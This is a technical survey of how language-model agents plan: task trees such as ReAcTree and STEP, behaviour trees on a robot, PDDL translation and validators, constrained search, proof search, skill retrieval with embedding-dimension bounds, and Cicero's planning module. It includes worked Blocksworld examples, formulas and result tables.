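ReAcTree is a tree that language models build while they act. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, give each subgoal to an agent node, which can reason in words, take an action or split its subgoal further. When it splits, it also chooses a control-flow node to run the parts:

- A sequence node runs them in order and stops at the first failure.
- A fallback node tries them in order until one succeeds.
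- A parallel node runs all of them, one after another despite its name, and takes a majority vote on whether they succeeded.

Given the task of putting wine and juice on the coffee table, ReAcTree created two parallel subgoals, one per drink, and used fallback nodes to search one room after another. The baseline, ReAct, keeps all its thoughts, actions and observations for a task in one growing history. It stayed in the kitchen and never found the wine, which was in a bedroom.

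Choi and colleagues tested both on WAH-NL, a set of 100 simulated household tasks in which the agent sees only nearby objects. They also varied two kinds of memory. One retrieves examples from similar past subgoals (for ReAct, from similar past tasks), and the other records where the agent has seen each object. The table shows the share of tasks completed by two sizes of the model Qwen 2.5:

| Memory | ReAct, 72B | ReAcTree, 72B | ReAct, 7B | ReAcTree, 7B |
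|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 31% | 7% | 2% |
| Object locations | 18% | 47% | 6% | 1% |
| Past examples | 26% | 48% | 10% | 18% |
| Both | 31% | 61% | 13% | 37% |

The large model went from 13% to 61%. The tree alone added 18 points, the two memories alone also added 18, and the remaining 12 appeared only when the system had both the tree and the memories. The small model did worse with the tree alone because it struggled with the more complicated example in its prompt.

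The benefit of the tree also depends on the model. With past examples but no record of object locations, LLaMA 3.1 70B completed 32% of tasks with the tree and 30% without it. With both, it completed 58% with the tree and 33% without it.

Much of the tree's value came from fallback nodes. With both memories, the 72B model completed 46% of tasks when it could use only sequences and 61% when it could also use fallbacks. Parallel nodes gave no further improvement. A fallback such as "try the next room" evidently helps a lot in tasks where the agent has to look for objects.

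Shorter prompts explain little of the gain. With LLaMA 3.1 70B, the average prompt had about 5,360 tokens in both systems, and the longest had 6,977 tokens with the tree and 8,316 without it. The averages are nearly equal partly because retrieved examples could fill up to 5,000 tokens in either system. Each agent node's prompt leaves out the history of other subgoals, and this may matter more than length. ReAcTree was also slower, averaging 199 seconds on 19 tasks that both systems solved, compared with 109 for ReAct.

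### STEP: deciding when to stop splitting

*STEP Planner* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two language-model prompts. One proposes the next subgoal from the parent subgoal, the previous step and the current observation. The other checks whether the subgoal corresponds to a single robot action and whether the robot can do it in the current situation. If both hold, the robot acts. If the subgoal is feasible but too broad, STEP splits it again. If it isn't feasible, STEP goes back to the parent and replans it. For example, a one-armed robot that is already holding a cup can't open a drawer.

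On the 100 WAH-NL test tasks, STEP completed 40%, while the baselines LoTa-Bench, ProgPrompt and SayCan completed 6%, 3% and 1%. These figures aren't comparable with ReAcTree's because the test conditions and baselines differ. On a real robot arm, STEP succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and LoTa-Bench in 25. All systems did well on short tasks with visible objects, but on tasks of five to eight steps with hidden objects, STEP succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and each baseline in 1 of 10.

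Nearly all of the gain here comes from the shorter context, so the tree seems to help mainly by letting the program leave out most of the history. When Zhou and colleagues kept the parent subgoal in the prompt but added every action carried out so far, success fell from 40% to 8%. When they also replaced the parent subgoal with the original instruction, success was 9%. The parent subgoal still helped somewhat, since the program completed 34% of individual subgoals with it and 27% without it.

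STEP's most common error was an extra or missing step, which occurred in 27% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the stopping check, because a language model can misjudge whether a subgoal is ready to execute.

### Behaviour trees on a robot

ReAcTree took its control-flow nodes from behaviour trees, which robot builders use to combine actions, checks and repetitions. In *From Dialogue to Execution* (Suzuki, Hori and colleagues, 2026), a language model asked clarifying questions and then wrote such a tree for making a smoothie. Each action node runs its own trained controller. A condition node then uses a vision-language model to check whether the action worked, for example whether the strawberry is in the blender. If it didn't, a retry node repeats the action up to three times, and if it still fails, a fallback node notifies the staff.

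The robot completed the task, with toy fruit and an unpowered blender. In separate tests of ten trials per action, it inserted a strawberry 3 times, a banana 6 times and a kiwi 6 times, closed the lid 7 times, and pressed both switches correctly every time. If attempts are independent, an action that succeeds with probability p succeeds within three attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

With retries, the success rate for one strawberry is 66%. Two in a row therefore succeed 43% of the time, compared with 9% without retries. Suzuki and colleagues estimate a success rate of 34% for the whole smoothie, or 6% if the customer wants six strawberries. They didn't test a version without a tree, so the tree's contribution apart from the retries is unknown.

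An explicit tree makes it possible to calculate these numbers before the robot moves. They show that the strawberry controller needs improvement, not the plan. The calculation doesn't include errors by the condition nodes. If a condition node reports a missing strawberry as inserted, the robot continues without inserting it.

### When the tree itself is wrong

A wrong split is easy to overlook in a tree without symbolic checks. Each agent node in ReAcTree decides when its own subgoal is done, so every node can report success while the task remains unfinished. Checking the final state against the original goal, independently of the nodes' reports, catches these cases. Choi and colleagues examined 39 failures of their best configuration and found that four involved a wrong split, two with a missing subgoal and two with an incorrect one. Failed searches (13), mistakes while acting (12) and ambiguous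 instructions (10) were more common. But splitting household tasks mostly takes common sense, so wrong splits may be more frequent in unfamiliar work.

If a method is missing, an HTN planner may find no plan. The same happens when the problem is impossible, so the builder can tell the two cases apart by giving the same start and goal to a classical planner, which doesn't use methods. If it finds a plan, the hierarchy has a gap. A step missing inside a method can be harder to notice. Puerta-Merino and colleagues show a model-written method for moving a block to the table that leaves out the unstacking. The planner still returned a plan, and nothing in the output marked it as wrong.

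Trees also differ in whether they can change during execution. STEP replans a parent when one of its subgoals fails the check. ReAcTree can add branches but cannot revise a wrong one. Suzuki and colleagues' behaviour tree is fixed before the robot starts, so the robot can respond only to problems the tree already covers. When it meets any other problem, it typically fails repeatedly at one node until it has used up its retries and has no alternative branch left. Suzuki and colleagues suggest regenerating only the part of the tree below that node, which would keep the work already done.

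## Searching for a plan with explicit rules for the actions

A classical planner can search for a plan without a task tree. It uses the rules for each action to work out which states the actions lead to, until it finds a state that meets the goal. A language model can do part of this work, and how the work is divided determines what the system can guarantee.

### Searching the three-block problem

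The three-block problem has 22 states. The hand is empty in 13 of them, with the blocks side by side, in a pair with the third block beside it, or in a tower of three. In the other nine, the hand holds one block. Breadth-first search visits the states in order of their distance from the start and keeps each one only once:

| Actions from the start | New states | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | C on A, B on the table |
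| 1 | 2 | holding C |
| 2 | 3 | all blocks on the table |
| 3 | 3 | holding B, A and C on the table |
| 4 | 5 | B on C, A beside them |
| 5 | 4 | holding A, B on C |
| 6 | 4 | A on B on C (the goal) |

The third column traces the shortest plan. The search checks every state at one distance from the start before moving to the next distance, so finding the goal after six actions proves that no shorter plan exists. The search also tries the tempting move of stacking B on C right away. The only possible action after that is to take B off again, which leads back to a state the search has already visited, so it abandons this branch.

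The rules eliminate most of the action sequences a planner could try. With three blocks, there are 18 different actions and about 34 million sequences of six actions. The rules allow only 142 of these from the starting state, and one of those reaches the goal.

Explicit search can also prove that a goal is impossible. If the goal is A on B and B on A, the search visits all 22 states, finds no match and stops. But the number of states grows very quickly as blocks are added. With ten blocks there are about 59 million states in which the hand is empty, so planners use heuristics to decide which states to explore first.

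There are five common ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | What the language model does | What the program does | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | writes the task in PDDL | finds the plan | one or a few per problem |
| Proposing and rejecting | writes whole plans | checks each plan | one per attempt |
| Restricted writing | ranks the legal actions | blocks illegal ones and runs a tree search | many per problem |
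| Code generation | writes the parts of a search program | runs the search | a few per domain |
| Simulation | picks each action | carries it out and returns the new state | at least one per action |

### Translating the task into PDDL

In the first arrangement, the model translates a written description into PDDL, specifying the action rules, the start and the goal. A classical planner then searches for a plan. Every plan it returns is correct for the PDDL it received, so mistakes can come only from the translation.

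Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, tested this on 100 problems in each of four domains and checked the resulting plans against the correct rules. When the description spelled out every precondition and effect, GPT-4o's translations led to correct plans for 60 of the 100 Blocksworld problems, compared with 33 when GPT-4o wrote the plans itself. When nonsense names replaced the usual ones, the translations led to correct plans for 70 problems, and GPT-4o solved none by writing the plans itself.

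Models trained to reason at length gained less from translating. o3-mini, already a strong planner, did not benefit, and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the more complex problems when it planned directly. Every model scored close to zero in a cocktail-mixing domain with 12 actions.

Everyday descriptions made the translation harder. People don't mention that the top block of a stack is clear, and the models often left it out. GPT-4o's most common mistakes were wrong facts in the start or the goal. It also wrote unstacking rules that didn't make the block underneath clear. With such a rule, A would never become clear in the three-block problem, so the planner would report that no plan exists.

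Some translation errors are harder to notice because the planner still returns a plan. Suppose the rule for picking up a block doesn't require the block to be clear. The planner finds a plan with four actions: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. C is still on A at the end, so the three blocks rest on each other in a circle. A validator that uses the same rules accepts this plan. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning in the LLM Era* that most translation systems check the syntax but rarely look for missing preconditions or unintended effects. A builder should therefore test the translated rules on small problems with known answers, including some that should have no solution.

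Saraiva and Kirste also find that writing a full specification in one go is brittle, and propose that the model build it step by step through tool calls. Classical PDDL needs a complete list of objects before planning starts, so some requests don't fit it. For example, to send a payment to all of someone's friends, a system first has to find out how many friends there are.

### Letting a validator reject bad plans

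The model can instead write the whole plan and leave the checking to a program. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). External critics check the model's plan, and if they reject it, the model tries again. ChatHTN's verifier tasks apply the same idea to the parts of a task tree. Every accepted plan is valid under the critics' rules, but the model may never write one that passes.

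Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this loop in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote complete plans for 102 Blocksworld problems from past planning competitions. When a validator rejected a plan, the model started again without being told what had gone wrong. Within 180 seconds per problem, it solved 65, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 87.

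The model typically needed two attempts on the problems it solved and ran out of time after 15 on the others. The formula for the smoothie robot's retries shows why retrying helps with some problems and not with others. At least one of 15 attempts succeeds 79% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, but only 14% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Feedback is supposed to raise that chance from one attempt to the next. However, Göbel and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gains from repeated prompting came from drawing more samples under a verifier, not from the critique. A fair test of detailed feedback would therefore compare it with plain retries that use the same number of tokens.

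### Allowing only legal actions

A program can also stop the model from writing an illegal action in the first place. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, built such a system for simulated household tasks:

1. A vision-language model explores the rooms and proposes facts, such as that an apple is in the fridge. A program records where an object is only after several views or a successful interaction confirm it.
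2. The recorded facts, the goal and written action rules form a planning problem in PDDL.
3. A language model writes the plan token by token. At each token, a program sets the probability of every continuation that can't become a legal action to zero.
4. Monte Carlo tree search tries many continuations, scores them, and gives more tries to the promising ones.

In the three-block problem, the model could begin only with "unstack C from A" or "pick up B". The search chooses between such options by the highest value of

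Q(v) + c · p(v) · √N / (1 + N(v))

where Q(v) is the value that earlier tries gave to option v, p(v) is the model's probability for it, N is the number of tries so far, N(v) is how many of them used v, and c is a constant. Suppose the model gives "pick up B" a probability of 0.7 and "unstack C" 0.3, and that c is 1. After 12 tries of the first and 4 of the second, the second term is 0.22 for "pick up B" and 0.24 for "unstack C". If both have the same Q so far, the next try goes to "unstack C", although the model prefers the other action. Q comes from standard planning heuristics, applied to the state at the end of a try.

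Every plan this system produces is legal under its rules, but a plan works in the real environment only if those rules are right and the system has identified the objects correctly. With unlimited tries, the search would find a plan if its search tree contains one.

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of household tasks, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. All versions started from the same recorded facts:

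| Version | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan directly | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Model reasons at length first | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Only legal actions, no search | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search, illegal actions allowed | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Only legal actions and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

On VirtualHome, where successful plans have at most eight actions, either the action rules or the search was enough alone. On ALFWorld, where plans can have up to 30 actions, following the rules without search often produced legal actions that missed the goal, and searching without the rules failed about as often. The rules mattered more than the size of the model. On ALFWorld, the full system reached 90.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model, while the 27-billion-parameter model choosing actions directly from images reached 26.9% and Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.8%.

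Most of the remaining failures were perception errors. In 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, the system missed an object or recorded it in the wrong place, for example a fork that blended into the tabletop. In another 1.0%, it had a usable description but missed the goal. The results look better than they would in a home because the goals came from the benchmark's symbolic labels, so the system didn't have to translate an instruction. The comparison of the system's parts also doesn't include a classical planner, which might have solved problems this short without a language model once the facts were in PDDL.

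### Writing the search program once

All three arrangements described so far call the language model again for every problem. Some earlier systems also used it to predict the possible next states during the search. Shlomi and colleagues measured 1.9 seconds per predicted state. At that rate, making one prediction for each of the 59 million ten-block states with an empty hand would take more than three years. According to Katz and colleagues' 2026 paper, the developers of such systems limited the depth and width of the search to keep the amount of computation manageable. As a result, the systems could miss plans that exist.

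Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, had the model write two functions instead, one that lists the next states and one that tests for the goal. An ordinary search program then runs them without the model. For Blocksworld, the first function could look like this in Python, with each tower written from bottom to top:

```
def next_states(hand, towers):
    if hand is None:                     # lift a top block
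        for t in towers:
            rest = {t[:-1]} if len(t) > 1 else set()
            yield t[-1], (towers - {t}) | rest
    else:                                # put the block down or stack it
        yield None, towers | {(hand,)}
        for t in towers:
            yield None, (towers - {t}) | {t + (hand,)}
```

From the start of the three-block problem, the successor function returns two states, one for lifting C and one for lifting B. If this function and the goal test are correct and the search is exhaustive, every plan the search returns is valid, and it finds a plan whenever one exists. *Thought of Search* solved every instance of four search problems from the literature with only a few calls to the model.

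Using a program to list the possible actions avoids a known weakness of language models, which often failed to list all the possible actions in a state on ACPBench Hard. A program can be correct for every state, and people can test it. Its typical failure is a bug that affects every problem. If the program left out the action of putting a block on the table, for example, the search would report many solvable problems as impossible.

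In *Thought of Search*, people checked and corrected the code, a step that Cao, Katz and colleagues set out to automate. Someone also had to decide how to represent a state. Katz and colleagues (2026) call this a major open problem for new areas such as websites, where nobody has listed the relevant facts in advance.

The model can also write a heuristic, an approach Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used for classical planning. A good one for Blocksworld counts two actions for every block that still has to move, or one if the hand already holds it. A block has to move if it is in the wrong place or if a block below it has to move. This heuristic gives 6 at the start, 4 with all blocks on the table and 6 if B is stacked on C first, while the true numbers of remaining actions are 6, 4 and 8. Unlike the count of missing goal facts, it doesn't make the wrong first move look like progress.

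The heuristic also never overestimates, because each of those blocks has to be lifted and put down at least once. A* search always continues from the state with the lowest sum of actions taken and estimated actions left, and it returns a shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates. A planner can still find plans quickly with a heuristic that sometimes overestimates, but those plans aren't guaranteed to be the shortest.

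Some systems skip the search and have the model write a program that solves every problem of one kind, such as "put all blocks on the table, then build the goal from the bottom". According to a 2026 paper by Katz and colleagues, such programs seem to suit agents that use apps better than translation or generated search code does, partly because a program can look things up while it acts. For realistic tasks, they consider it most promising to use programs for some subtasks and one of the other two methods where search is needed. But the model's strategy is sometimes wrong, so builders have to test it on problems the model has not seen.

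### Giving the model a simulator

In the last arrangement, the model searches and a program only tells it what each action changes. Göbel and colleagues connected Claude Haiku 4.5 to a PDDL simulator with seven tools. The model could list the legal actions, carry one out, see the new state, return to the start and have a finished plan checked.

On the same 102 problems, the model solved 68 with the simulator and 65 without it. With one run per problem, a difference of three could be due to chance. The simulator also raised token use from about 45,000 to 255,000 per solved problem. A finished plan that passes the check is valid, but the model may stop too soon. On six problems it stopped with the answer that no plan existed, although it had solved four of them when it wrote whole plans.

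The simulator hardly helped, even though it supplied the list of legal actions, which language models often get wrong. Göbel and colleagues think this is because it showed the model whether an action was legal but not whether it led toward the goal. A programmer's failing test is more informative because it points to a specific fault. They propose returning an estimate of the distance to the goal after each action, but have not tested this. Results could also differ with a stronger model.

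### Language models, symbolic planners and hybrids on the same tasks

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) combines three of these arrangements in a system called SCLPlan. An engineer writes the action rules, and a language model translates the instruction into a PDDL goal. Before every action, a symbolic planner looks for a complete plan using the objects found so far. If it finds none, the language model proposes the next action. A program checks that action's preconditions and, where it can, inserts the steps needed to meet them.

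If the model proposes putting an apple in a closed fridge, for example, the program can first insert an action that opens the fridge.

Byrd and colleagues compared the parts on 134 ALFWorld tasks, on 16 harder tasks in a simulated home, and on 10 tasks with a four-legged robot that has an arm:

| Planner | ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | Harder tasks, GPT-4o | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
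| Language model alone | 35.1% | 61.9% | 31.2% | 5 of 10 |
| With precondition check | 81.3% | 97.0% | 75.0% | 7 of 10 |
| With check and symbolic planner | 99.3% | 98.5% | 93.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Symbolic planner alone | not tested | not tested | not tested | 3 of 10 |

These ALFWorld scores aren't comparable with those of Albinhassan and colleagues, because here the agent read descriptions of the rooms and didn't have to recognise anything in images. The precondition check alone produced most of the gain, so it is a good first addition to an existing agent.

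On ALFWorld, the symbolic planner supplied about 80% of the actions. On the harder tasks, it supplied only 6% of the actions with GPT-4o, and adding it to GPT-4o-mini lowered the number of solved tasks from 11 to 10. One of these tasks was "Cook an egg" without any action for cooking. The model has to work out that a pan on a hot stove will cook the egg, because no rule states this.

One of the robot's tasks was to put a bag next to a traffic cone, but a person nearby had the bag and would only trade it for a drink. The symbolic planner failed because nobody had written a rule for this, while the language model succeeded. The language model on its own failed to put all the items it found in a red container, which the symbolic planner did. With ten tasks per system, the difference between 7 and 10 could be chance, but the difference between 3 and 10 is probably real.

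### Searching for proofs with a checker

Proving a theorem has the same structure as planning when a program can check each step. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer verifies, the state is the set of statements still to prove. An action is a tactic, a command that replaces a statement with simpler ones. The proof is finished when no statements are left.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. A trained network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, Lean carries out or rejects each tactic, and a tree search decides which branch to continue. Some tactics split a statement into several, all of which the search must prove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof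 solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after computing for up to several days.

People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement expresses the original question, so translation errors are as dangerous here as in planning. The rules of Blocksworld give a complete list of actions in every state, while in proof search the number of possible tactics is practically unlimited. AlphaProof tries only the tactics its network suggests, so a failed search doesn't show that the theorem is false.

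### Models that search in their own text

Reasoning models can compare options, notice mistakes and backtrack in the text they write before answering, which weakens the case for adding a search program. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled the competition winners without any tools, and Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Huang and Zhang's results with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a strong reasoning model may also lose little by skipping the translation into PDDL.

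The results of Albinhassan and colleagues, where written reasoning hardly helped, don't refute this, because they come from an open model with 27 billion parameters. They do show that rules and search can greatly help someone who has to run a small model on a robot. For a builder who can use a frontier model, explicit search is most useful for guarantees, optimal plans and lower costs.

A validator is enough to guarantee that a plan is valid, however it was produced. Guaranteeing that a plan will be found, or that none exists, requires an exhaustive search that can finish. Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 of Göbel's problems, which left open whether they were solvable. The two language-model setups solved five of those 15 between them, so running both kinds of planner is sensible when finding a plan is important.

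Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible, and that they know of no purely generative method that guarantees this. However, on problems solved by all the systems that Göbel and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly wrote shorter plans than a version of Fast Downward that spends its remaining time improving its plan. On one group of seven problems, Haiku's plans averaged 78 actions and Fast Downward's averaged 93. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model remembered good Blocksworld solutions from its training, which they could test by changing the names. A short plan is enough for many uses, but proving that no shorter one exists requires a search.

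Writing explicit rules saves more work when many problems share them. At Göbel's rate of about 45,000 tokens per solved problem, solving a thousand problems would take 45 million tokens, while a search program needs no tokens once it is written. For a few problems in an unfamiliar domain, writing and testing the rules may take longer than asking a strong model and validating its answer.

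## Choosing a strategy or a skill

A search program tries actions from a fixed list, while many language-model agents work from a library of skills (written instructions or small programs for one kind of job), tools and records of past solutions. The library may hold thousands of items. A library that large doesn't fit in a prompt, so the agent has to pick a few items before it starts. Usually it embeds the task and each item's description, then picks the items with the highest cosine similarity to the task.

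### Picking skills by similarity

Similarity search works well if the right skill stands out from the others. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a small text encoder searched pools of 100 skills for the one that fit a task. It ranked the right skill first 84% of the time when the other skills were random, but only 53% of the time when they were similar to it. Even with similar skills, the right one was in the top five 78% of the time. Short descriptions are part of the problem. *SkillFusion* (2026) cites a study of 80,000 skills in which using the full text of each skill, not just its metadata, put the right one first 31 to 44 percentage points more often.

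Choosing skills by similarity is harder when a step needs several of them together. In the three-block problem, the request "put A on B and B on C" resembles the stacking skill but doesn't mention unstacking, which the plan has to start with. Similarity search compares each skill with the request separately, so a skill's score doesn't reflect whether other skills depend on it.

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) compared five ways of giving skills to GPT-5.6-Sol on the same 100 robot tasks:

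| Source of the skills | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 36% |
| Embedding similarity | 42% |
| Set selected for each task | 63% |
| Fixed set of 17 skills | 69% |
| Fixed set of 10 skills | 77% |

On seven tasks, embedding search returned no skill for acting, and the robot did nothing. The fixed sets are reconstructions of two existing robot systems, so someone had presumably already worked out which skills belong together. An agent that handles many kinds of work has no such set.

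*Group of Skills* (2026) therefore retrieves groups of skills and labels the parts of each group, so that the agent knows where to start, which skills support the first one, what to check and what to avoid. Another option is to record every skill's preconditions and effects, as PDDL does for actions. A classical planner can then find the missing unstacking step.

### How many combinations a vector can return

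Similarity search also has a mathematical limit. With 1,000 skills there are 499,500 possible pairs. If any pair might be the right one for some step, the skill vectors must be arranged so that some query for each pair ranks those two skills above all the others.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many numbers per vector this requires. All their vectors have length one, and every wanted item must score at least 2γ higher than every unwanted item. If every set of k items out of n has such a query, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

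d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k items. The proof is short. Two queries that want different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because otherwise they couldn't both have their margins. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, that ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

This table gives the minimum dimension for γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 between wanted and unwanted items, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard:

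| Items in the library | 2 wanted | 10 wanted | 100 wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 42 | 329 |
| 10 million | 14 | 61 | 521 |

These numbers are much smaller than the 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions of common encoders, so the bound doesn't stop an agent from finding ten skills among a thousand. It becomes an obstacle when a search has to return 1,000 documents out of 10 million, which takes at least 4,257 dimensions. The true requirement is higher than the bound. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without text, they needed 19 dimensions to cover all pairs of 100 items, where the bound is 4.

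The first version of the paper used a different bound, based on sign rank, which is the smallest dimension in which every wanted item can get a positive score and every unwanted item a negative one. Weller and colleagues now call this the weaker requirement, because it assumes no margin between the two. The dimension needed depends only on the number of items wanted, not on the size of the library. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any k items.

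A small construction shows how so few numbers can be enough. Give item number i the list (i, i², i³, i⁴), and give a query for items 3 and 7 the list (420, −142, 20, −1). The dot product is then

441 − (i − 3)²(i − 7)²

which is 441 for items 3 and 7 and lower for every other item, however large the library is. To make all vectors length one, shrink them and add a fifth number that fills up the length. With 1,000 items, the wanted items then win by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the slightest noise in an encoder's output would reverse the ranking. The stronger bound comes from demanding a margin that survives such noise.

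### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues turned the problem into a test called LIMIT. Each document describes an invented person and what that person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two people do. The queries use nearly every possible pair of 46 people, and the other documents, almost 50,000 of them, are irrelevant to all the queries. This table shows the share of the relevant documents that each system found:

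| System | 50,000 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per document) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 1.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

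The last five systems store one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers per document. Too few dimensions can't fully explain their scores, since directly optimised vectors solved the 46-document version with 12 numbers each. S and colleagues make the same objection. The encoders have enough dimensions, but their training didn't produce useful vectors for these documents.

It is unclear whether more training fixes this. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on similar examples, and it still found at most 2.8% of the relevant documents in its top ten. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that S and colleagues closed much of the gap by fine-tuning for the task. The result appears to depend on how the fine-tuning is done.

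BM25 does well on LIMIT because the query and the document use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the names of the things people like with synonyms in the 46-document version, BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding. Keyword search suits exact names, such as those of tools and file formats, while embeddings suit paraphrases. Running both and merging the results takes little compute.

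### Several vectors per item

A multi-vector encoder keeps one vector per token instead of one per document. For each query vector q, it finds the best-matching document vector p, and the score is the average of these matches:

score(Q, P) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q max_p (q · p)

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proved that single vectors sometimes need vastly more numbers to reproduce such scores closely. But a search only needs the right order, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that short single vectors can still rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one in Jayaram's example. They then found a different family of examples in which short single vectors cannot produce even the right ranking.

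Some queries list several requirements and accept alternatives for each, such as a request for a skill that reads PDF or Word files, runs on Linux or macOS, and reports by email or chat. For these queries, single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with the number of requirements m, while the size of a multi-vector representation, with one query vector per requirement, grows only like m⁶. If each requirement has L alternatives, every requirement the document meets adds 1/√L to a sum, and every requirement it misses adds nothing. The score is this sum divided by m. The proof sets L to 4m², so with three requirements a document scores 0.167 if it meets all of them and at most 0.111 if it misses one.

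The theorem describes growth and has no bearing on practical sizes. Even for two requirements, each vector in the construction has more than 700 million numbers.

ANDOR, a test that Agarwal and colleagues built from the same kind of query, provides better practical evidence. It has 50,000 clothing descriptions, and each query has seven to nine mandatory categories such as colour or fit. Jina Embeddings v4 can produce both single-vector and multi-vector embeddings. After the two were fine-tuned jointly, the multi-vector version found about twice as many of the matching products in its top two and 62% more in its top 100. In principle, five dimensions would be enough for these queries, because each has only two matches, so the test again measures what encoders learn. The multi-vector version needs more storage. At 128 numbers per token, a description of 100 tokens takes 12,800 numbers, compared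 with 2,048 for Jina's single vector.

### Letting the model read the candidates

These theorems apply to systems that encode the query and the item separately as vectors and compare them with a fixed formula, so they don't cover a language model that reads the candidates. A model with the task and the skill descriptions in one prompt can compare them with each other and work out that stacking B on C requires C to be clear. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. That was a lookup task with exact matches, so the result doesn't prove that a model will choose skills that work together.

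The 46 documents total about 4,600 tokens, and the full set of 50,000 would total about 5 million. A large library therefore needs a first search to produce a shortlist, and the model can't choose anything the search missed. On the full LIMIT set, every single-vector system left more than 80% of the relevant documents out of its top 100. If a request has several parts, the agent can search for each part separately and read the combined results. If the library is small enough, it can skip the search and read every description. But retrieval can still save money. In *SkillRet* (2026), retrieved skills cut an agent's costs on command-line tasks by 10% without lowering its success rate.

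### Cicero: planning the moves before writing the messages

A strategy module takes part of the decision away from the language model. The best-known case is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy and described in the journal *Science* in 2022. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. Players have to make alliances, and any of them may break a promise. Cicero worked in four steps:

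1. It predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm looked for good moves against those predictions, without straying far from how people play.
3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters received the intended moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to, and wrote a message to fit them.
4. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have hurt Cicero's position.

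Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the people, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

Cicero's planner produced a list of moves in the game's notation, so the other parts of the system had something definite to work with. Its planning also seems to have mattered more than its dialogue. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games with people and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and had limited ability to persuade and deceive.

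### The Modular Agentic Planner

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, split planning among six modules. Each module is GPT-4 with its own prompt and at most three examples:

- The TaskDecomposer proposes a subgoal.
- The Actor proposes actions.
- The Monitor checks them against the rules, and sends illegal ones back with an explanation.
- The Predictor describes the state that each action would lead to.
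- The Evaluator estimates how many steps remain from that state.
- The Orchestrator decides whether the planner has reached the subgoal or the goal.

The planner explores two actions at each of two levels and takes the one that leads to the best predicted state. Mondal and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 on its own, prompted in three ways. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| Task | Plain request | With worked examples | With chain of thought | Modular planner |
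|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path between rooms, 4 steps | 20% | 42% | 47% | 95% |
| Path to a reward after one door changes | 54% | 38% | 69% | 85% |
| Path to a reward after the rewards change | 31% | 54% | 54% | 48% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 disks | 11% | 46% | 42% | 74% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 4 disks | 2% | 1% | 5% | 24% |
| PlanBench package delivery | 7% | 12% | 17% | 24% |
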